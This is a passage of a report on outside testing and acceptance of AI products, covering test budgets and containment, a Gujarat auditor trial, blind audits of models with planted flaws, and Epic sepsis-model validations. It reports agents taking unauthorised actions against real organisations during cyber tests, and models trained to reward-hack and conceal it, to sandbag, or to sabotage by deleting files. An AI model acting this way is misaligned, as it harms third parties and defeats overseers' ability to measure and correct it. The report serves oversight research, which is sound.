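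The budget matters for the same reason. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites tests by AISI in simulated computer networks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

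Later results in AISI's *More compute, more capability* help explain why. The number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time the task would take a skilled person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 80 percent reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours. But on HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI now tests at several budgets to see where performance stops rising.

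A test budget can be too large. OpenAI notes that an excessive budget in a safeguard test can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. A buyer testing how reliably an agent does routine work should use the budget it plans to pay for, because customers won't see results that depend on spending ten times as much. The playbook doesn't list claims about routine reliability separately, although they are probably what most buyers care about.

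The outside tester should make the final choice of harness after hearing the developer's advice. Developers know how to get the best out of their models, but they don't always benefit from doing so. A developer has a reason to suggest a strong harness when it wants to sell a coding agent, and a weak one when a high score on a hacking test would delay a release. OpenAI says it gives testers detailed guidance on getting the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. It also suggests Codex's open-source harness for comparisons between companies' models. That harness might suit OpenAI's models best, so a tester should try at least one other.

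### Containing the test

A test shouldn't affect anyone outside it. This is fairly easy to ensure for the scribe, because the firm uses invented patients and disconnects the software from the hospital's real records. Agents that can attack computers are much harder to contain.

In a post on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two cyber evaluations by outside testers in which models had acted beyond the boundary of the test. AISI ran one of them, and had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' underlying abilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unauthorised actions directed at real people or organisations. The investigation found no resulting harm, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, ran the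 other. It had meant to isolate the models from the internet, but a configuration mistake left them connected, and a real website was affected.

The organisation that runs the test environment should be responsible for containment, because it controls the network connection, watches the test and can stop it. Both testers traced much of the problem to their own setups. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation live, and had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. It also acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says that such events occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A tester who checks only a sample of runs could easily miss something so rare. Irregular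 also describes a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for careful review.

The developer is also responsible, because it decides whether to supply a model with weaker safeguards and often knows more than the tester about what the model can do. It should therefore disclose relevant risks and refuse to supply such a model to a tester that can't contain it. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, isolation, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and incident notification. Irregular plans to document each setup, agree on it with its customers, and recheck evaluations before each run.

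Without such an agreement, each organisation may assume that the other has checked the setup. The agreement can also set a deadline for reporting problems. AISI detected the activity on 28 July, but OpenAI says it learned of it on 3 August. A buyer without security expertise shouldn't design the containment, but it can ask for a written plan and the name of the person who can stop the test.

After an incident, the tester should prove that the repairs work before it resumes testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, includes this among ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. AISI had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was able to resume most of its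 testing after it tightened internet controls, monitored tests as they ran and changed how it designs evaluations.

### Running and scoring the test

The firm should begin with a small trial run on spare cases. This may reveal a problem, such as the software cutting off long recordings, before the firm has used up its held-out set. During the full run, the firm should save every input and output so that someone else can check the scoring later.

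Clinicians could score all 299 notes, ideally without knowing which product wrote them. A language model could score them more cheaply, but small scoring errors matter a lot when failures are rare. If the scoring model wrongly flags 1 percent of good notes, even a perfect scribe would fail the zero-failure test 95 percent of the time. If the scoring model instead misses 30 percent of bad notes, passing the test shows only that the failure rate is below about 1.4 percent.

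The International Network recommends checking a scoring model against human judgements on a representative sample. For an acceptance test, clinicians should also check every note the model flags, because a single failure can decide the result.

### Checking that the result is valid

The outside firm next has to check whether anything has distorted the scores. OpenAI's playbook lists several possible causes. A model may have seen the questions during training, refuse to answer, or face a question that is impossible to answer correctly. It may also gain credit through a shortcut, called reward hacking, or behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. NIST advises testers to review transcripts for cheating and close the loopholes that allow it.

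Whether some of these problems arise depends on the claim being tested. If a tester wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a refusal doesn't show that it can't. In the hospital's test, a refusal is a failure, because the doctor doesn't get a note.

The firm should decide before the test which problems make a trial invalid, and replace each invalid trial with a fresh case. Otherwise it could change the verdict by discarding one inconvenient failure. It should also examine successes as carefully as failures. People naturally look for mistakes in the test when a product fails, and the developer certainly will, but a faulty case can just as easily let a bad note pass.

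The developer should be able to see the evidence for each failure and challenge the result, since it may know of a fault in the test. The outside firm should decide each challenge using the rules everyone agreed on earlier.

### Accepting, rejecting or accepting with conditions

The hospital should make the final decision, because it will be responsible for using the scribe. FINOS likewise recommends that the business owner formally approve the system, with a record of any accepted risks. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for UK government bodies, has senior officials and governance boards decide, while external assessors review the evidence. When failures would mainly hurt people other than the buyer, a regulator may need to decide instead.

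The outside firm can report whether the scribe met the criteria, but the hospital should decide whether to use it, because the firm doesn't know how the scribe compares with the hospital's alternatives, such as notes by tired doctors. AISI also warned in 2024 that the science of evaluation was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

If the scribe meets the criteria, the hospital can accept it for the use that the firm tested. Otherwise, the hospital should reject it, even if it missed by only one failure. One failure in 299 trials supports a failure rate limit of about 1.6 percent, and a hospital willing to accept that limit should have set it at the start.

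The hospital may also accept the scribe with conditions. For example, if the scribe passes in general practice but fails in psychiatry, where doctors discuss many more medicines, the hospital could limit it to general practice. It could also require doctors to confirm every prescription in the note, though it should test whether they catch the errors. Such conditions are reasonable if the evidence supports the narrower use, but the hospital shouldn't use them to lower the pass mark after seeing the results.

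If the developer repairs a rejected scribe and resubmits it, the firm needs new cases, since the repairs may work only for the old ones. Repeated attempts also make a false acceptance more likely. A scribe that still fails 1 percent of the time has about a 14 percent chance of passing at least one of three tests that allow no failures. The hospital should therefore limit the number of attempts or require more trials each time.

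### Which changes require a retest

Under the UK framework, departments should retest a model whenever it changes, including when they add new data, install a new release or modify the surrounding software. AISI's list of reasons to retest also includes new tools, such as web search, and outside developments that let people get more out of an existing model. AISI therefore thinks a model might need another evaluation even if its developer has changed nothing.

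A full test after every small update would be too expensive. The hospital and the firm could agree in advance on different responses to different changes:

- No retest for a change that can't affect the notes, such as a new colour scheme.
- A smaller test on fresh cases for new instructions to the model or a new note template.
- A full acceptance test for a new underlying model, a new language or use in a new kind of clinic.

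The smaller test can detect a serious decline, but it can't show that the original claim holds for the new version. If the scribe completes 60 new trials without a failure, the firm can conclude only that the new version's failure rate is below about 5 percent.

The developer should have to report every change, but the outside firm should decide which category it belongs to. Otherwise, the developer could avoid a test by calling a change minor. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that a small change to ordinary software may have limited consequences, while a change in an AI system's parameters can be significant.

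The hospital should also schedule some tests for times when nothing seems to have changed. ISO/IEC consider it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once a system is in use. New drugs come onto the market, for instance, and the scribe may not recognise their names.

### How this compares with official standards

The Australian standard requires several of these steps. Agencies must define how a test case passes or fails, have people verify the test's design, and measure performance against metrics defined in advance, as *Statement 27* specifies. They must also consider whether a single run is enough for a system whose outputs vary. But the standard calls only for "a degree of independence" between testers and developers, which two teams in the same company could probably satisfy. Agencies also choose the threshold and the number of trials. The standard recommends, but does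 not require, that they assess the statistical significance of the results.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 adapts an existing series of software-testing standards to AI. It tells organisations to identify the risks of a system, estimate how likely and serious they are, and choose tests accordingly. For example, an organisation worried about bias might test the training data as well as the finished model. Acceptance testing comes last, after tests of the individual components, how they work together, and the whole system. It typically checks whether end users find the system acceptable.

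This sequence suits a developer, who can test each part while building it. An outside firm often has access only to the finished product, so it may have to run the last stages without seeing the results of the earlier ones. A buyer could partly make up for this by asking the developer for its earlier test records, which the specification requires organisations to produce.

Much of the other guidance concentrates on measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff, though it also invited comments from procurement specialists. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST released another draft in August to help organisations build evaluations around their own objectives. The International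 Network expressly leaves the interpretation of results out of its guidance. Buyers can therefore find detailed advice on measuring a failure rate, but will mostly have to decide for themselves what rate to accept.

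## Experiments on who pays the tester and what the tester can see

Even a carefully designed test can mislead a buyer if the tester wants to please the developer or sees too little of the system. The best evidence on how payment affects testers comes from an experiment on pollution audits in India, in which researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. The evidence on access to the system comes mostly from exercises in which one group hides a flaw in a language model and another tries to find it.

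### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Under the usual arrangement, each factory chose and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. A firm could lose its certification for a false report, and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row.

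These safeguards worked badly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying only 24,000 on average. Some auditors presumably saved money by inventing readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it, and made four changes:

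- They chose each factory's auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the work and left a small profit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings in unannounced visits, called back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors for accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

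The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with a second measurement under both systems.

| Measurement near the end of the trial | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
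| Back-check readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of all readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' average reading compared with the back-check, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |

Here "just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

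In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new system, so the difference in reporting did not arise simply because the new system attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

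The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. These factories were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

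### What the trial can show about AI

The researchers introduced the first three changes together because they had too few factories to test each one separately, so the trial can't show how much good a central pool would do by itself. When the fourth change, pay for accuracy, began, the pollution reported by auditors under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend and to the other auditors. This suggests that the pay had an effect, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

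Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, an auditor hoping to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The Gujarat trial therefore does not prove that pooled funding would fix AI evaluation.

Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply in other sectors, and there are reasons to expect AI to be different. In Gujarat, a college could return to the same chimney within weeks and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator could rerun a fixed set of questions, but would have no equivalent measurement to repeat if the first evaluator had been searching for unknown problems. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, more than the trial needed, whereas qualified AI evaluators are scarce. An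 AI evaluator may need weeks to learn a system, which makes frequent reassignment expensive. Where reassignment is expensive, the researchers suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

AI evaluators may also be more honest than Gujarat's auditors, so there may be less bias to remove. But the trial shows that the same firm can give quite different reports when its incentives change, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a tester's professional standards will outweigh a conflict of interest.

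### Blind audits of models with planted flaws

To pay AI testers for accuracy, someone would need to know the right answer. Researchers can arrange this by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors, who don't know what it is, to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

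In 2025, an automated auditor that holds hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

Auditors did much worse in an exercise on sandbagging, where a model hides how capable it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute with two partners. One team prepared five models, of which two deliberately underperformed on some tests and three were honest but had distracting quirks. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. Calling every model honest would have been correct for three of the five.

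The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This helped them catch the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved honest models, so the auditors couldn't treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. That ambiguity may not matter to a developer who wants to know how capable a model is, since the training reveals the ability either way.

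In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An Anthropic researcher who didn't know which were the saboteurs classified all five correctly within two hours. But the team had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, and some deleted files or stated their intentions outright.

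The researcher had help from an automated auditor, which had already produced about 2,100 transcripts. On its own, it exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged damning evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised the results. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An outsider who got only the summary might have passed those two saboteurs.

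AuditBench is the largest of these experiments. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI auditor investigate each one repeatedly with different tools. The auditor could make ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

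The auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58 percent with its best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that looked inside the model did worse than this. They helped with some of the easier models, but on the models most thoroughly trained not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse on average with them than with chat alone. It sometimes followed false leads, or saw the right evidence but failed to interpret it. The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a more capable auditor might benefit more from the same tools.

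| Blind audit | Had anyone trained the models to hide the flaw? | Auditors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Yes | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
| Taylor and colleagues | Yes, with honest decoys | One human team | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, then 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | No | One human with an AI auditor | 5 of 5 classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Yes, to varying degrees | AI auditor | 36% success with chat alone, 58% with the best tool |

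These results are compatible because the exercises differed greatly in difficulty. Auditors can catch a model that misbehaves openly, but they often fail when someone has trained it to conceal the problem. The evidence on access is less clear, because Taylor's auditors improved after they were allowed to train the models, but by then they had also spent more time with them. None of these exercises directly compared outsiders with insiders who had the same access.

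### Whether planted flaws are too easy to find

Anthropic has cited successful blind audits as evidence that it would notice if a real model had dangerous goals. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR objected that the behaviours planted in the early audits were broad, common and easy to trigger, so catching them is weak evidence that an auditor would catch a subtle or rare problem. METR called this a minor issue and still agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk from the models was very low.

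Later experiments partly address the objection. One behaviour in AuditBench was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. The auditor rarely found this by chatting with the model. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it found the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations of two such models, because the model kept inventing users from Anthropic. However, the tool worked by revealing traces of the training that had planted the behaviour, and a flaw that arose by accident might not leave such traces.

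Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may make their models easier to audit than real ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that training could also make models harder to audit. They trained their models directly to underperform, so the models never had to write out reasoning that an auditor might have read. A real model that works out a plan to deceive its testers might be easier to catch.

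Evidence from real models is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws they have. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, which made the evaluators suspect that other problems remained. They also worried that the model could recognise artificial tests and behave better in them.

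A rough calculation shows how little a clean audit may be worth. Suppose 10 percent of models have a hidden flaw, and auditors never raise a false alarm. If they find 58 percent of flaws, as the AuditBench auditor did with its best tool, the chance that a model has a flaw after a clean audit is:

(0.10 × 0.42) ÷ (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 0.042 ÷ 0.942 = 4.5 percent

On the hardest group of AuditBench models, the tools succeeded 22 percent of the time on average. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing lowers a 10 percent chance of a flaw to 8 percent. A buyer should therefore ask what kinds of planted flaw the tester has found before, and how often.

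### Degrees of access

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for defining it, which separately considers access to the model, information about it, and time.

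With black-box access, a tester can send the model questions and read its answers. The tester may also get to see the model's written reasoning or use a version without safety training. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets the tester train the model further on chosen examples. White-box access adds a full view of the internal calculations and more control over the training. The developer can provide all of this through an interface to its own servers, without giving the tester the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

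The information testers receive can range from a list of safeguards to full internal test reports and detailed breakdowns of the training data. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got only a week. The auditors in the sandbagging exercise had 240 person-hours, or seven and a half working days for a team of four, and still misjudged most of the models.

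Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels:

- AL1, with black-box access and minimal information, might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2, with grey-box access and substantial information, might suit a release with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3, with white-box access and comprehensive information, might suit a much larger jump, or a case where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

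They interpret these levels as matching the Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes, and they expect the standards to change.

More access lets a tester support stronger claims, but it's much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. A tester who gets a model to write one working cyberattack has shown that it can, but a hundred failures could also mean that the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) or that the tester prompted it badly.

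| What the tester gets | A claim it can support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The released product | The product failed, or passed, these particular tests | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Black-box access before release | The model has a dangerous ability, or a safeguard can be beaten | Whether the model lacks an ability it didn't show |
| Grey-box access | The model's abilities probably don't exceed a certain level, even after further training | Whether it has hidden behaviours that the training didn't bring out |
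| White-box access | Several kinds of evidence, internal and external, point to the same conclusion | Whether the tester has read the internal evidence correctly |
| Company records and staff | The developer's account of its training, tests and safeguards is accurate | Whether the developer has concealed something from the tester |

The experiments suggest that permission to train the model is often the most useful addition to black-box access. Training restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, while AuditBench's tools for looking inside models usually helped less than better prompting. Taylor and colleagues caution that their models may have been easier to restore than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own. Even so, a tester with a limited budget should probably ask for permission to train the model before asking for full access to its internals.

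Companies sometimes give outside testers more access than the public gets. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Such access still counts as black-box in Charnock and colleagues' scheme.

### How much the tester has to take on trust

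Even a tester with excellent access to a model may have to take the developer's word that customers will use the same one. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can justify. At higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and more on their own checks, and they examine the whole organisation rather than mainly a particular system.

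AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system and matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable models. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company, including those from models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-2 a realistic near-term goal for the leading developers.

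They don't think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors would monitor the developer continuously and could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. For now, even a very good audit partly depends on the developer's honesty, so the audit report should specify which facts the auditors checked and which they accepted on the developer's word.

### Protecting the developer's model and the tester's questions

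Deeper access makes leaks more damaging. Charnock and colleagues warn that a tester who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. White-box access could in extreme cases help someone reconstruct the weights. A malicious tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. A tester who works for several companies might accidentally pass secrets between them. The developer also has to spend staff time supervising testers.

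To reduce these risks, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers, give testers temporary accounts, log what they do and have them read sensitive documents on site. Charnock and colleagues think such measures, which are common in other industries, can probably make the risks manageable. However, these measures mostly protect the developer. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer could still record the tester's questions.

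Secure enclaves could hide the developer's model weights from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read. The developer would load its model and the tester its questions, both in encrypted form, and the enclave would release only the results they had agreed on. Both parties would still have to trust the maker of the hardware and check the software that runs inside the enclave. Current versions also require everyone to be online at the same time.

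A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular score while keeping the weights secret, and could later prove that customers are using the same model. In the simplest arrangement, though, the developer runs the test and so sees the questions. The tester could withhold the questions until the developer has committed to a model, but would need new ones next time. Zero-knowledge proofs also need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large models.

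Both methods work best for a fixed test with a simple score. They are less suited to a search for hidden behaviour, because the auditor has to read the model's answers and decide what to ask next. An enclave that released only average scores would have withheld the transcripts that exposed two of Anthropic's three saboteurs.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read directly. This might work for routine records, but a summary can lose the decisive evidence, as happened in the Anthropic experiment. It may be safer to follow another of their suggestions and let a few members of the audit team read the originals on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.

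## Medical and commercial AI products tested again by outsiders

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what auditors should find. Nobody knows this in advance for a commercial product, but outsiders can often compare its predictions with what happened later. Hospitals can do this readily because their records show which patients became ill, so medicine has some of the best evidence on whether products perform as well elsewhere as their developers report.

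### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

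In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital, and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67 percent, even though it raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group it could have helped most.

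Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the researchers chose a low threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The threshold affects the number of alerts but can't explain the low AUC, which takes every threshold into account. The chosen threshold was also within Epic's recommended range. The objection about tuning is fairer, although a hospital that installed the model without tuning it would have got roughly the performance the researchers measured.

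Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. As he explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the cases doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them.

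A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital tested how much this mattered. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they counted only those made before the first order for a blood culture, a test for infection. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs of the doctors' suspicions. This would be a form of leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs.

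The Epic sepsis model's results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of nine hospitals where the model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The average AUC across all the studies it pooled was 0.65. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

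Patel and colleagues also compared some of Epic's other models with the company's figures. A model that predicts patient deterioration had a pooled AUC of 0.79, compared with Epic's 0.80. One that predicts hospital readmission scored 0.70 against Epic's 0.73, but the pool included a study of outpatients receiving intravenous antibiotics, where it scored 0.51. Among general hospital patients it scored 0.69 to 0.76. A lower outside score may therefore come from testing a model on an unusual group, and doesn't by itself show that the developer exaggerated.

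### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It trained this version on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis and let hospitals retrain it on their own patients' data. Epic's tests at three sites gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

This time, the results supported the developer's figures. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The new version lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Wong and Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 study, so a friendlier team can't explain the favourable result.

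The model still performed differently at each site. The table shows the results when the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60 percent of the sepsis cases they counted.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
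| Sepsis cases the researchers left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable prediction, so the researchers left them out. The last row counts them as missed, which reduces the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60 to 42 percent. This figure matters more to a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model, because those patients still need treatment.

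False alerts also remain a problem. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would occur within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the model saved lives. Their definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it excluded patients with untreated sepsis.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations used version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1 and so could not rely on good test results for version 2.

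### Why an outside result differs from the developer's

The 2021 study differed from Epic's evaluation in its patients, its definition of sepsis and its rule about timing. It could show that the model worked badly at Michigan, but not how much each difference contributed to that result. To separate the causes, a tester has to change one of them at a time.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and compared its scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance. A developer and an outside tester who used different definitions could therefore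 report AUCs up to 0.09 apart for the same predictions.

The mix of patients mattered even more. In about 68 percent of visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Counting only patients admitted to hospital lowered the AUC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. A model can get a high overall score partly by recognising healthy people, which is of little use to a doctor on a ward.

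How a tester counts predictions can also change the result. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals that hadn't retrained it. When they used one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86. When they checked every hour whether the model's latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC averaged 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

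Tuttle and colleagues think the first method is biased in the model's favour. It takes a patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis usually have short stays, which give the model fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Other teams got much better results for individual predictions, including 0.84 at Mass General Brigham. But those hospitals had retrained the model and the researchers had averaged the results differently, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

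| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients | Score separate groups of patients at the same hospitals | Version 2: 0.89 for all visits, 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department |
| Different definition | Compare the same scores with several definitions | Version 2: 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Leakage | Drop predictions made after clinicians began to act | Version 1: 0.87 for the whole stay, 0.53 before a blood culture |
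| Different counting | Score each stay once, then score each hour | Version 2: 0.86 and 0.62 |
| Different workflow | Run the model silently, then with live alerts | Wong and colleagues couldn't do this because the hospitals relied on the alerts |
| Overfitting | Compare the development data with new patients at the same hospitals | Requires the developer's records |

Overfitting means that a model has learned peculiarities of the data used to build it. If a model's accuracy drops on new patients at the hospitals where the developer built it, overfitting is the likely cause. If accuracy drops only at other hospitals, their patients or practices probably differ. An outsider who tests only at a new hospital measures the total drop and can't separate the two causes, so the developer's own results on new patients at the original hospitals are useful even to a sceptic.

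For the first Epic model, timing appears to be the main explanation. Counting predictions from the whole stay gave an AUC of 0.87 at Michigan, above the range Epic reported, so it's unlikely that Michigan's patients were simply too difficult. But the second version may still have leakage. At Mass General Brigham, its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, a common step when doctors suspect sepsis. A similar restriction by Wong and colleagues lowered the AUC by at most 0.02.

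### Comparing several products on the same images

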